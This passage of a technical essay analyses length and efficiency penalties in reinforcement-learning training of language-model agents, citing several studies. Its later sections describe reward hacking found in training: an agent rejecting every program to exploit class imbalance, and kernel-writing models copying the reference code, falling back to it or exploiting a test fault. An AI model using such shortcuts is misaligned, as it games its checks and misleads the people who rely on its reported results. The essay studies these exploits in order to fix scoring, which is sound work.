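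Penalising length only on successful attempts also helps the agent succeed on hard tasks, provided some attempts succeed. Suppose a task needs four times as many tokens as the earlier one, so that its success rate is 0.70 × (1 − e^(−L/40)), where L is the length in thousands of tokens. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens on every attempt, the agent stops at about 22,400 tokens and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If the penalty applies only to successes, it continues to about 37,600 tokens and succeeds 43 per cent of the time. On the earlier task, the same change raises success only from 60 to 62 per cent. Extra tokens reduce the expected reward less when most attempts fail, because failed attempts are not penalised.

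If long failures carry no extra penalty, a failing agent can loop until it reaches the limit. Capping repeated commands addresses this more precisely than penalising every long failure.

In *SlimSearcher*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter search agent with a reward that multiplies three terms: correctness (1 or 0), economy in tool calls and economy in tokens. With all three terms, the agent answered 69.9 per cent of questions correctly on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, using 20.1 rounds of tool calls per question. When they removed the correctness term, so that efficiency earned reward even if the answer was wrong, accuracy fell to 13.6 per cent and the agent almost stopped searching, with 0.07 rounds per question.

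Xie and colleagues describe the resulting answers as immediate and vacuous, but the agent still wrote 4,239 tokens per question, down from 7,237. It cut its searching more than its writing. The experiment is an extreme case because the reward no longer depended on the answer. It does not show how much harm a small efficiency penalty on failed attempts would do alongside a reward for success.

### The shape of the charge

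A constant penalty per token reduces accuracy most on tasks that need long attempts. With the success curves above, the accuracy lost is λ multiplied by the number in the exponent (10 or 40), so a task that needs four times as many tokens loses four times as much. A penalty that grows with the logarithm of length avoids this. The table compares a constant penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens with a logarithmic penalty of 0.1 × ln(length / 10,000) that starts after 10,000 tokens. Both apply to every attempt, and every task has a maximum accuracy of 70 per cent.

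| Task | Success rate after L thousand tokens | Constant charge | Logarithmic charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.70 × (1 − e^(−L/5)) | 65% at 13,200 tokens | 67% at 15,300 tokens |
| Medium | 0.70 × (1 − e^(−L/10)) | 60% at 19,500 tokens | 67% at 30,700 tokens |
| Long | 0.70 × (1 − e^(−L/40)) | 30% at 22,400 tokens | 67% at 122,700 tokens |

Each task loses about three points under the logarithmic penalty, because doubling the length adds the same penalty whatever the starting length. The losses are this similar because all three curves have the same shape, but the general pattern should hold more widely. The same property means that a logarithmic penalty does little to restrain very long attempts, so the run still needs a limit.

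Kim and colleagues use a logarithmic charge on successes only. A successful attempt with n generated tokens and a free allowance of N earns

1 if n ≤ N, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N.

With α = 0.1, a solution earns 0.93 at twice the free length, 0.86 at four times and 0.77 at ten times. α also has to fit with the rest of the reward. FrogNano gets 0.5 for a correct repair that hits a limit before it finishes. With α = 0.5, a finished repair would earn less than that once it passed 2.7 times the free length, so the agent would earn more by continuing until the system cut it off. With α = 0.1, this could happen only beyond 148 times the free length.

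Composer 2's charge has an adjustable curve:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x is the weighted sum of tokens, calls and turns, and k and q control the curvature. At q = 0 the charge is linear, and as q approaches 1 it becomes logarithmic. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, it behaves like a square root:

| x | Total charge C(x) | Cost of a little more work, per unit of x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
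| 10 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 18.1 | 0.10 |

Cursor made the penalty rise more slowly as effort grows because people notice extra effort more on a quick request than on a task that already takes hundreds of tool calls. Suppose x counts one unit per 10,000 tokens and one per five turns, and an agent reads six files totalling 12,000 tokens. Reading one file per turn gives x = 2.4 and a penalty of 1.69. Reading them all in one turn gives x = 1.4 and a penalty of 1.10, which is 0.59 lower. If the agent had already used 50 units on a long task, saving one unit would reduce the penalty by only about 0.14. The penalties in this example exceed a pass/fail reward of 1, so they would have to be scaled down for use with that reward.

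### Comparing attempts with the shortest success

A fixed free allowance will be too generous for some tasks and too tight for others. Xie and colleagues instead compare each successful attempt with the cheapest successful attempt at the same question in the same group. If an attempt uses C tool calls and the cheapest success uses C_min, its excess is δ = (C − C_min) / C_min and its multiplier is

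2e^(−δ) / (e^(−δ) + 1).

A second multiplier does the same for tokens. Suppose a group of four contains three successes and a failure:

| Attempt | Tool calls | Tokens | Call multiplier | Token multiplier | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.60 |
| Success | 10 | 12,000 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.41 | +0.06 |
| Success | 15 | 16,000 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.13 | −0.66 |
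| Failure | 20 | 20,000 | – | – | 0 | −1.00 |

The longest successful attempt gets a negative advantage, so the update makes a correct approach less likely. This is harsh if the attempt used the extra calls to check its answer. But when only one attempt solves a question, that attempt gets the full reward regardless of length, which protects rare successes on hard questions.

The success with the fewest tool calls may also be a lucky guess. If one attempt answers correctly from memory without any tool calls, C_min is zero. The published formula avoids dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant, such as 0.00000001, to the denominator. Even one search then counts as an enormous excess, so every success that used a search gets a multiplier close to zero. Adding 1 to the denominator instead would give an attempt with one search a multiplier of 0.54. Xie and colleagues want agents to stop searching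 for things they know, but you can't tell from a group of sampled attempts whether the agent knew the answer or guessed it.

In their experiments, adding the efficiency terms to otherwise identical training saved a lot of work with a small loss of accuracy. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, tool-call rounds fell from 74.1 to 47.2 and accuracy from 33.9 to 32.8 per cent. Accuracy also fell by a point or less on two other benchmarks, but rose from 64.1 to 69.9 per cent on GAIA. Prompting another search agent to avoid repetition and limit its tool calls saved much less work and lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks.

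Because the comparison uses the current policy's own attempts, the standard tightens as the policy gets faster. The formula sets no point at which attempts are short enough. A budget calculated once from earlier successes avoids this, but may become outdated as the agent learns better methods.

### When to apply the charge

Kim and colleagues trained FrogNano in five rounds and added the length penalty only in the third. By then the agent's reasoning had grown long enough to slow training, and checkpoints with very long trajectories had become harder to improve. The penalty held down the number of generated tokens without noticeably lowering performance.

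Liu, Cao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for delaying the length penalty. They first reward extra length in wrong answers, then penalise it once the trend in training accuracy falls below a threshold. Their marginal-gain condition doesn't justify the delay by itself, since a late penalty that ends at λ stops the policy at the same point as one that was λ throughout. The delay helps only if it matters how the policy gets to that point. They describe accuracy as an S-shaped function of length, on which the first extra tokens add little. With an early penalty, an agent that starts on this flat stretch would lose reward by working longer, which could keep it from reaching the steep part.

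Accuracy is an unreliable guide to when an efficiency penalty should start. In the T1 run, the training reward and the held-out score both levelled off before the held-out score rose again, so a penalty set to start when either one levelled off could have started too soon.

Moonshot AI's Toggle makes the timing less critical by switching the pressure to be brief on and off throughout training. In the constrained phase, a correct response earns nothing if it exceeds the task's token budget, which is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct responses, measured once at the start. The budget applies only to tasks that the model solves often enough. In the free phase, length doesn't affect the reward.

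Suppose the budget is 20,000 tokens and the threshold is a pass rate of one half. If six of eight attempts succeed, any successful attempt over 20,000 tokens gets zero reward in the constrained phase. If only two succeed, both keep their full reward, whatever their length. Moonshot alternates phases because models trained under a rigid budget often couldn't make use of a larger one later. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* reports that Toggle cut the output of an earlier Kimi model by 25 to 30 per cent with negligible loss of performance, and that repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. These results compare the model before and after Toggle, so they don't show whether alternating works better than a constant budget.

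The Nanbeige LLM Lab's *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026) also alternates constrained and free phases, but replaces Toggle's cliff at the budget with a slope. It sets each problem's budget b at the median length of earlier correct responses, and the constrained phase subtracts

α × p × (L − b) / (L_max − b)

from the reward of any response longer than b. Here p is the current pass rate on the problem and L_max is the maximum length. With α = 0.5, a budget of 12,000 tokens and a maximum of 64,000, a response of 25,000 tokens loses 0.094 if the pass rate is 75 per cent, but only 0.016 if it is 12.5 per cent. The formula charges failures as well as successes, but not on problems where every attempt fails, since p is then zero. As long as α is below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

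The trained model became more accurate and used fewer tokens on six benchmarks, but these gains came from several training stages combined. An earlier stage used a reward model that gave higher scores to correct answers that ended properly and lower scores to repetitive ones. That stage alone cut the average output on PinchBench-V2, a set of everyday agent tasks, from 20,515 tokens to 11,808, while accuracy rose from 55.9 to 75.5 per cent. Much of the waste evidently came from loops and failures to stop, which a trainer can target without penalising length. The lab applied its length formula only to reasoning problems, so the formula's effect on multi-turn agents is unknown.

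### Using a hard limit as the whole penalty

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, ask whether these refinements are needed. Their only length penalty is a reward of zero for any response over 4,000 tokens. Earlier attempts to shorten responses this way reduced accuracy, which they blame on the training algorithm rather than the penalty.

A low limit cuts off many good responses, so which attempts earn a reward depends partly on luck. GRPO can magnify the effect of that luck. Suppose one of 16 attempts at one question finishes correctly within the limit, and eight of 16 do at another. GRPO gives the single success an advantage of 3.87 and each of the eight an advantage of 1.00. DLER also subtracts each group's mean reward, but it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch held only these two groups, the advantages would be 2.39 and 1.27, so the rare success would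 get less than twice the advantage of each of the eight, instead of nearly four times.

Liu, Dong and colleagues measured the problem on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model before any training. The average variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit to 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit. In training, GRPO's accuracy on competition problems kept falling. With batch-wise normalisation, accuracy recovered after about 100 steps and finished around 3 per cent higher with about the same number of tokens.

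That still didn't restore all the lost accuracy, so they made two more changes. They raised the upper clipping threshold, because the tokens it removed were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning. They also replaced questions on which every attempt earned the same reward. Early in training, all 16 attempts earned zero on nearly half of the questions. Later, questions that the model always solved made up about 40 per cent of the batch, and these shortened responses to about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

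With all of these changes, average length over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on every benchmark. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried more elaborate penalties with the same training recipe, but these shifted the balance between accuracy and length without improving the trade-off. A hard limit also saves compute, because generation stops when a response reaches it.

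With a 6,000-token limit, a stronger 8-billion-parameter model's responses became 55 per cent shorter, but its score on one competition fell from 66.4 to 63.5 per cent. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that was too easy for the model. They restored the score and kept most of the reduction in length by scaling down the largest quarter of the weight changes and adding only those to the original model.

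A hard limit alone probably would not work as well for agents. These models answered mathematics problems in one response, so an attempt that was cut off gave no answer, whereas a coding agent that is cut off may already have fixed the bug. The finding about normalisation is more likely to apply to agents, because any reward that many attempts miss by chance can distort the advantages in the same way.

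### An order of choices

1. Remove waste that has a more specific cause, such as failed summaries, a biased loss or an agent that doesn't know how to finish.
2. Decide how many tokens, turns or seconds an additional solved task is worth, and use that to set the size of the charge.
3. Charge for whatever is scarce when people use the agent, and watch for work moving into anything that remains free.
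4. Charge successful attempts only, after a free allowance, and handle looping failures separately.
5. Use a logarithmic or similarly flattening charge if tasks differ widely in length. A constant charge may be enough if they don't.
6. Calculate the advantages for a few real groups, including one where every attempt succeeds and one where every attempt fails. If small differences in length produce large advantages, change the normalisation or discard those groups.
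7. Start the charge after the agent has learned to do the work, and include phases without it if the agent may later have a larger budget.
8. Log the task reward and the charge separately, because their sum can rise when attempts get shorter even if the agent solves no more tasks.

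## Whether efficiency rewards prevent over-optimisation

An efficiency reward might shorten attempts, keep training stable, or stop the training reward from rising while real performance does not improve. Only the third effect prevents over-optimisation, and the first two can occur without it. For example, an agent that learns to look up published fixes may finish in three turns and train stably.

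### Shorter attempts

Length penalties usually shorten attempts, as they did for SlimSearcher and DLER. One exception is the T1 team's experiment in which turns passed 50 despite a penalty. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the penalty failed.

They refer readers to *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) for the length-shaping variants they tried. That paper describes how the same group at Tencent generated its training tasks, and includes a PPO run on a 27-billion-parameter agent with "customized reward shaping". Turns rose in that run too, from about 20 to more than 30, with most of the growth after step 30. The agent also improved, from 41.2 to 49.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 22.7 to 32.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench Hard. If the shaping included a length term, it didn't stop the growth in turns, but in this case stopping it might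 have been a mistake.

There are at least three plausible reasons why a penalty like the one in the failed run would have no effect:

- **The charge was too small.** Each extra assertion was worth 0.05 in the T1 reward. If passing one more takes ten turns on average, the agent gains by continuing under any charge below 0.005 per turn.
- **The critic was too noisy.** In one of the 27-billion-parameter experiments that Yang and colleagues describe, the variance of the critic's errors was 40 times the variance of the returns it was meant to predict. Differences of a few hundredths in reward would be hard to learn from under those conditions.
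- **The growth had another cause.** Agents that repeat work because their summaries failed will go on doing so whatever the penalty.

When attempts keep getting longer despite a length penalty, a trainer can narrow down the cause by sampling several attempts at each of a few tasks and comparing their length with their total reward, including the penalty. If longer attempts still earn more, the penalty is too small. If shorter attempts earn more, the fault is more likely in the critic, the loss or the harness.

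Even when a penalty works, the average length doesn't show which tasks got shorter. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, looked at how training changes answers to questions that a model can already solve. They chose the questions that one checkpoint solved reliably, kept that list fixed, and followed it through the run. The "length-scaling tax" at a later checkpoint is

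(L − L*) / L*,

where L is the average length of its answers to those questions and L* is the shortest average from any checkpoint that was accurate enough on them. If the shortest average was 1,000 tokens and answers now take 1,400, the tax is 40 per cent.

In a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, accuracy on the fixed set of questions hardly changed while the answers kept getting longer. The table shows how much length 400 steps of training added to answers on questions the model could already solve before training.

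| Training problems and token limit | Tax on easy questions | Gain in accuracy, all test questions |
|---|---|---|
| All problems, 4,096 tokens | 42.9% | 11.8 points |
| All problems, limit raised to 8,192 for the last 100 steps | 33.7% | 12.6 points |
| Hard problems only, 4,096 tokens | 53.9% | 11.8 points |

Training only on hard problems gave no extra accuracy and made answers to easy problems even longer. Wan and colleagues point out that GRPO provides no training signal on questions where every attempt succeeds, so nothing in the update keeps those answers short. Hard questions still change the weights the model uses for all questions, so it learns to write longer answers to easy ones too.

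The extra text on easy questions contained more hesitation, self-correction and repeated phrases. It was probably wasteful, but it wasn't over-optimisation, because the answers stayed correct and the reward was accurate.

Their remedy uses self-distillation instead of a length penalty. On questions that the current model solves, self-distillation replaces reinforcement learning and trains the model to match the token probabilities of a running average of its own earlier versions. Unsolved questions keep the ordinary reward. Because the average changes slowly, it retains some of the brevity of earlier checkpoints without limiting the model to their weaker abilities. On multi-turn agent tasks, this reduced the tax from 31.4 to 13.7 per cent.

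On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for search agents, self-distillation shortened attempts at easy tasks without reducing accuracy, whereas a length penalty reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the penalty also discouraged searching on questions the agent hadn't yet solved, where a long search sometimes finds the answer. This result covers only one penalty on one benchmark, and a better-designed penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

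### Stable training

The best evidence that efficiency pressure can stabilise a run comes from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to judge solutions to programming-contest problems. The agent reads a problem and a submitted program, chooses tests to run in a sandbox, and decides whether the program is correct. If it decides the program is wrong, it must also produce an input on which the program fails.

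The paper's main measure is "hack success", the share of incorrect programs that the agent breaks with a valid input. A higher figure is better. The term is unrelated to reward hacking and comes from programming contests, where competitors "hack" each other's submissions by finding inputs that break them.

The length penalty subtracts 0.6 from an attempt's reward, but only when all of these conditions hold:

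- The attempt earned at least 0.9 before the penalty.
- At least a quarter of the attempts in the group tied for the highest reward.
- The attempt was longer than the upper quartile of those top-scoring attempts.

Suppose that eight of 16 attempts earn 1 and the other eight earn 0. The penalty cuts the reward for the two longest successes to 0.4, which lowers the group's mean from 0.5 to 0.425. Deng and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the six shorter successes get an advantage of +0.575, the two longest get −0.025 and the failures get −0.425. Training therefore stops reinforcing the longest successes but discourages them much less than the failures. If only three of the 16 attempts succeed, the penalty doesn't apply, so a rare solution to a hard problem keeps its full reward.

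When the reward levelled off, they switched the penalty on by hand for three periods of 20 steps, with 50 steps between periods. They compared two runs from the same checkpoint, one with this penalty and one without. The penalised run had shorter responses and fewer timeouts, and it avoided the other run's late fall in mean reward.

Without the penalty, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 steps, and the share of aborted attempts rose from 13.6 to 26.6 per cent. Nearly all the aborted attempts had run out of time. The median number of turns stayed at nine, so a turn limit would not have helped.

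Part of the length penalty's benefit may come from how the system handled timeouts. An attempt that ran out of tokens stayed in the training data with zero reward, but one that ran out of time was left out of the update. As with the filtering of truncated attempts, nothing directly discouraged the agent from running past the time limit. The length penalty may have made up for this, in which case scoring timeouts caused by the policy as failures might have had some of the same effect.

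Timeouts can also lower the mean reward without any change in the agent's judgement. If finished attempts earn 0.80 on average and aborted attempts earn zero, a rise in the abort rate from 13.6 to 26.6 per cent lowers the mean from 0.69 to 0.59.

But the unpenalised agent did get worse at its job. The share of programs it judged correctly fell from 74.8 per cent at step 79 to 57.8 per cent at step 179. Hack success hardly moved, from 59.8 to 60.9 per cent, because two changes cancelled out. The agent wrongly accepted fewer of the incorrect programs (17.7 per cent, then 11.3), but more of them ended in timeouts (4.5 per cent, then 17.7).

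Those two kinds of error together rose by only 6.8 points. If they were the only ways to misjudge an incorrect program, most of the 17-point fall must have come from correct programs that the agent rejected or never finished checking. A trainer who tracked only hack success would have missed this. Deng and colleagues report that verdicts stayed more accurate in the penalised run.

This is good evidence that a carefully limited penalty can prevent a decline, though it comes from one pair of runs. It does not show that the penalty closes the gap between reward and real performance, because in the unpenalised run the reward fell along with the accuracy of the verdicts. The decline was therefore already visible in the ordinary training log.

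Applying the penalty at every step did some harm. The median response first fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, when hack success peaked at 62.3 per cent. It then fell to 12,900 tokens, and hack success slipped to 59.1 per cent. The median number of turns dropped from ten to seven, and mean reward fell from 0.777 to 0.755. By that point only 1.1 per cent of attempts were aborted, so little waste remained.

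The threshold helps explain why the pressure to be shorter didn't stop there. It depends on the lengths of the group's own successes, so some of those successes will nearly always count as too long, however short they have all become. The 3.2-point fall in hack success may be partly noise, because each score has a standard error of at least 2.4 points if the scores came from the paper's validation set of 400 programs.

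A length penalty can also destabilise training. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. When they tried a length penalty from Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 on a 14-billion-parameter model, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its reward collapsed, both within ten steps. They left the penalty out of the final training recipe, which used a 32-billion-parameter model.

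The task may have made the penalty unusually harmful. A kernel with one syntax error earned nothing, so early in training many groups probably had few or no successes. In such groups, a penalty that also applies to failures mostly rewards giving up early. In the final run, responses first got shorter, then longer again as the model attempted more sophisticated kernels. Baronio and colleagues raised the response limit from 16,000 to 22,000 tokens at step 30, and the reward kept climbing.

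They did have a problem with useless text, but they found a different remedy. When training went on too long, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense, and more of its responses hit the length limit. An early sign was that it opened its reasoning differently. The starting model always began with "Okay, ", but later checkpoints wrote things like "Okay Amigos". These odd openings became more common around step 48, about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared.

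A KL penalty slowed learning without making the model more stable. Dividing the loss by a constant instead of each response's length, and limiting the size of each update much more tightly, delayed the nonsense until about step 100. The rising truncation rate here was a symptom of instability, and the remedy that worked did not penalise length.

Timing seems to matter as well. SWE-check's developers reported that training the code-checking model for speed from the start produced shallow behaviour, while a two-phase schedule avoided it. This fits the result in *Beyond the Verdict*, where the penalty helped when applied briefly to an agent that could already do the task.

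### The gap between reward and real performance

An efficiency reward can prevent over-optimisation only if it makes the training reward a better guide to real performance. The main difficulty is shortcuts that take little work, because a length penalty raises their reward relative to longer solutions.

Deng and colleagues found one such shortcut in a diagnostic run before they settled on their reward. In that run, they rewarded the agent only for reaching the right verdict. Since 85 per cent of the training programs were incorrect, the agent could earn an average reward of 0.85 by rejecting every program. The training reward rose, but validation accuracy stayed between 56 and 58 per cent. Tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to less than one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45 to more than 70 per cent.

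In this case of over-optimisation, the agent's attempts became shorter, and a length penalty would have pushed it in the same direction. Changing the scoring helped. Under the new reward, correctly rejecting a program earned only 0.05 by itself, and providing an input that broke the program earned another 0.75. The agent earned smaller amounts for valid inputs and for naming the right type of failure. An agent that rejected everything without evidence would now average about 0.04.

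Under the new reward function, the agent still earns the full reward for accepting a correct program whether it tested the program or guessed, because no single input can prove a program correct. Guessing "accepted" every time would earn an average of 0.15, since 15 per cent of the training programs are correct. The length penalty makes this problem slightly worse. If many attempts accept the same correct program, those that tested it most thoroughly are likely to be the longest and so lose 0.6, while a lucky guess keeps its full reward.

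Deng and colleagues also tested a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong acceptance, which made the agent more cautious. On the harder part of their benchmark, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 77.8 to 81.0 per cent, but the share of correct programs it accepted fell from 76.7 to 62.9 per cent. They left this penalty out of the final version because rejecting correct programs is harmful too. Still, it targeted wrong acceptances directly, which a penalty on token use can't do.

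The kernel-writing models found shortcuts that were just as brief. Each task came with a working reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model was supposed to replace that program with faster CUDA code. Some models copied the reference. Others wrote a broken kernel with an instruction to run the reference if the kernel failed. A subtler shortcut was to rewrite the easy operations and leave the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch.

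Under the scoring formula, copying the reference could earn more than writing an original kernel. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference, and an incorrect one earned nothing, so a copy earned 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. An original kernel that ran at 0.61 times the reference speed, as one did in the paper's worked example, earned only 0.91. Another, at 1.06 times the reference speed, earned 1.36, just 0.06 more than the copy.

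If the faster kernel took 12,000 tokens of reasoning and the copy took 1,000, a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens lowers the faster kernel's reward from 1.36 to 1.24 and the copy's from 1.30 to 1.29, so cheating now earns the higher reward.

Baronio and colleagues addressed these exploits by giving zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's built-in operations or the fallback construction. They also fixed a fault in the test software that let a kernel pass after computing only part of its output, because the rest was still in memory from the reference program. None of these fixes depended on length. The same paper reports another problem with what the reward counted. Rewarding kernels just for compiling led the model to write kernels that compiled but gave wrong results.

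Self-distillation has a similar weakness. It preserves the model's earlier behaviour on tasks that the scorer marks as solved. If that behaviour was an exploit, training will preserve it and probably keep it brief.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested the question more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using methods that train a model on a fixed set of human preferences instead of on fresh attempts. They found that penalising length did not relieve over-optimisation and might make it worse. Training could evidently exploit flaws in the preference data other than length. The result is only suggestive for agents, because these models wrote single answers and did not have to pass executed tests.

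### When a budget does limit an exploit

The argument against relying on efficiency rewards is that they block one way for the policy to get unearned reward without fixing the flaw in the scoring. The KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested has the same limitation, since it also restrains the policy and leaves the scoring unchanged.

Still, some exploits take a lot of work, and a limit on work makes those harder. Suppose a faulty test passes at random 2 per cent of the time, and the agent can submit its work repeatedly. With 200 tries, it has a 98 per cent chance of passing at least once. With ten tries, the chance is 18 per cent. The agent now has much less to gain from the test, though the test is just as faulty. A budget could also restrain an agent that keeps working only to collect trivial assertions, the behaviour that worried Yang and colleagues in their smaller model. However, a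 limit of ten test runs would also stop some legitimate repairs that need more.

Whether a token penalty helps therefore depends on whether exploits use more or fewer tokens than sound solutions. Suppose eight attempts at a task include two sound solutions of 30,000 tokens, two exploits of 10,000 tokens that also pass, and four failures that receive 0. With no penalty, all four passing attempts receive 1, which is 0.5 above the group's mean. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens on passing attempts, the sound solutions receive 0.7 and the exploits 0.9. The mean falls to 0.4, so the exploits are 0.5 above it and the sound solutions only 0.3, and training would reinforce the exploits more strongly. If the exploits took 30,000 tokens and the sound solutions 10,000, the penalty would favour the sound solutions by the same margin.

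Before adding a length penalty, a trainer can check whether it is likely to help. After applying stricter tests to a sample of passing attempts, the trainer can easily compare, task by task, the lengths of those that fail (the false passes) with those that still pass. If the false passes are shorter, a length penalty will tend to increase their share, and the trainer should fix the scoring first. If they are longer, a penalty may reduce them for a while, but it won't protect against a shorter exploit that the agent hasn't found yet.

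A full test needs four runs from the same checkpoint, with and without the penalty, under both the original scorer and a repaired one. It then compares all four using stricter checks that none of them trained on. These figures are invented to show the results we would see if the penalty only saved tokens.

| Scorer | Length penalty | Task reward | Passes that fail strict checks | Strict success | Mean tokens |
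|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.70 | 30% | 0.49 | 38,000 |
| Original | Yes | 0.68 | 32% | 0.46 | 22,000 |
| Repaired | No | 0.58 | 8% | 0.53 | 36,000 |
| Repaired | Yes | 0.57 | 8% | 0.52 | 24,000 |

The second run has the lowest strict success of the four, but it looks successful when judged by the training log alone, because it keeps nearly all of the task reward and uses 42 per cent fewer tokens. The two runs with the repaired scorer earn lower rewards but do better work. If the penalty prevented over-optimisation, the second run's strict success would be close to theirs.

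Trainers who can't do all four runs can still learn a good deal from the first two if they save passing attempts from both and apply the strict checks to equal-sized samples from each.
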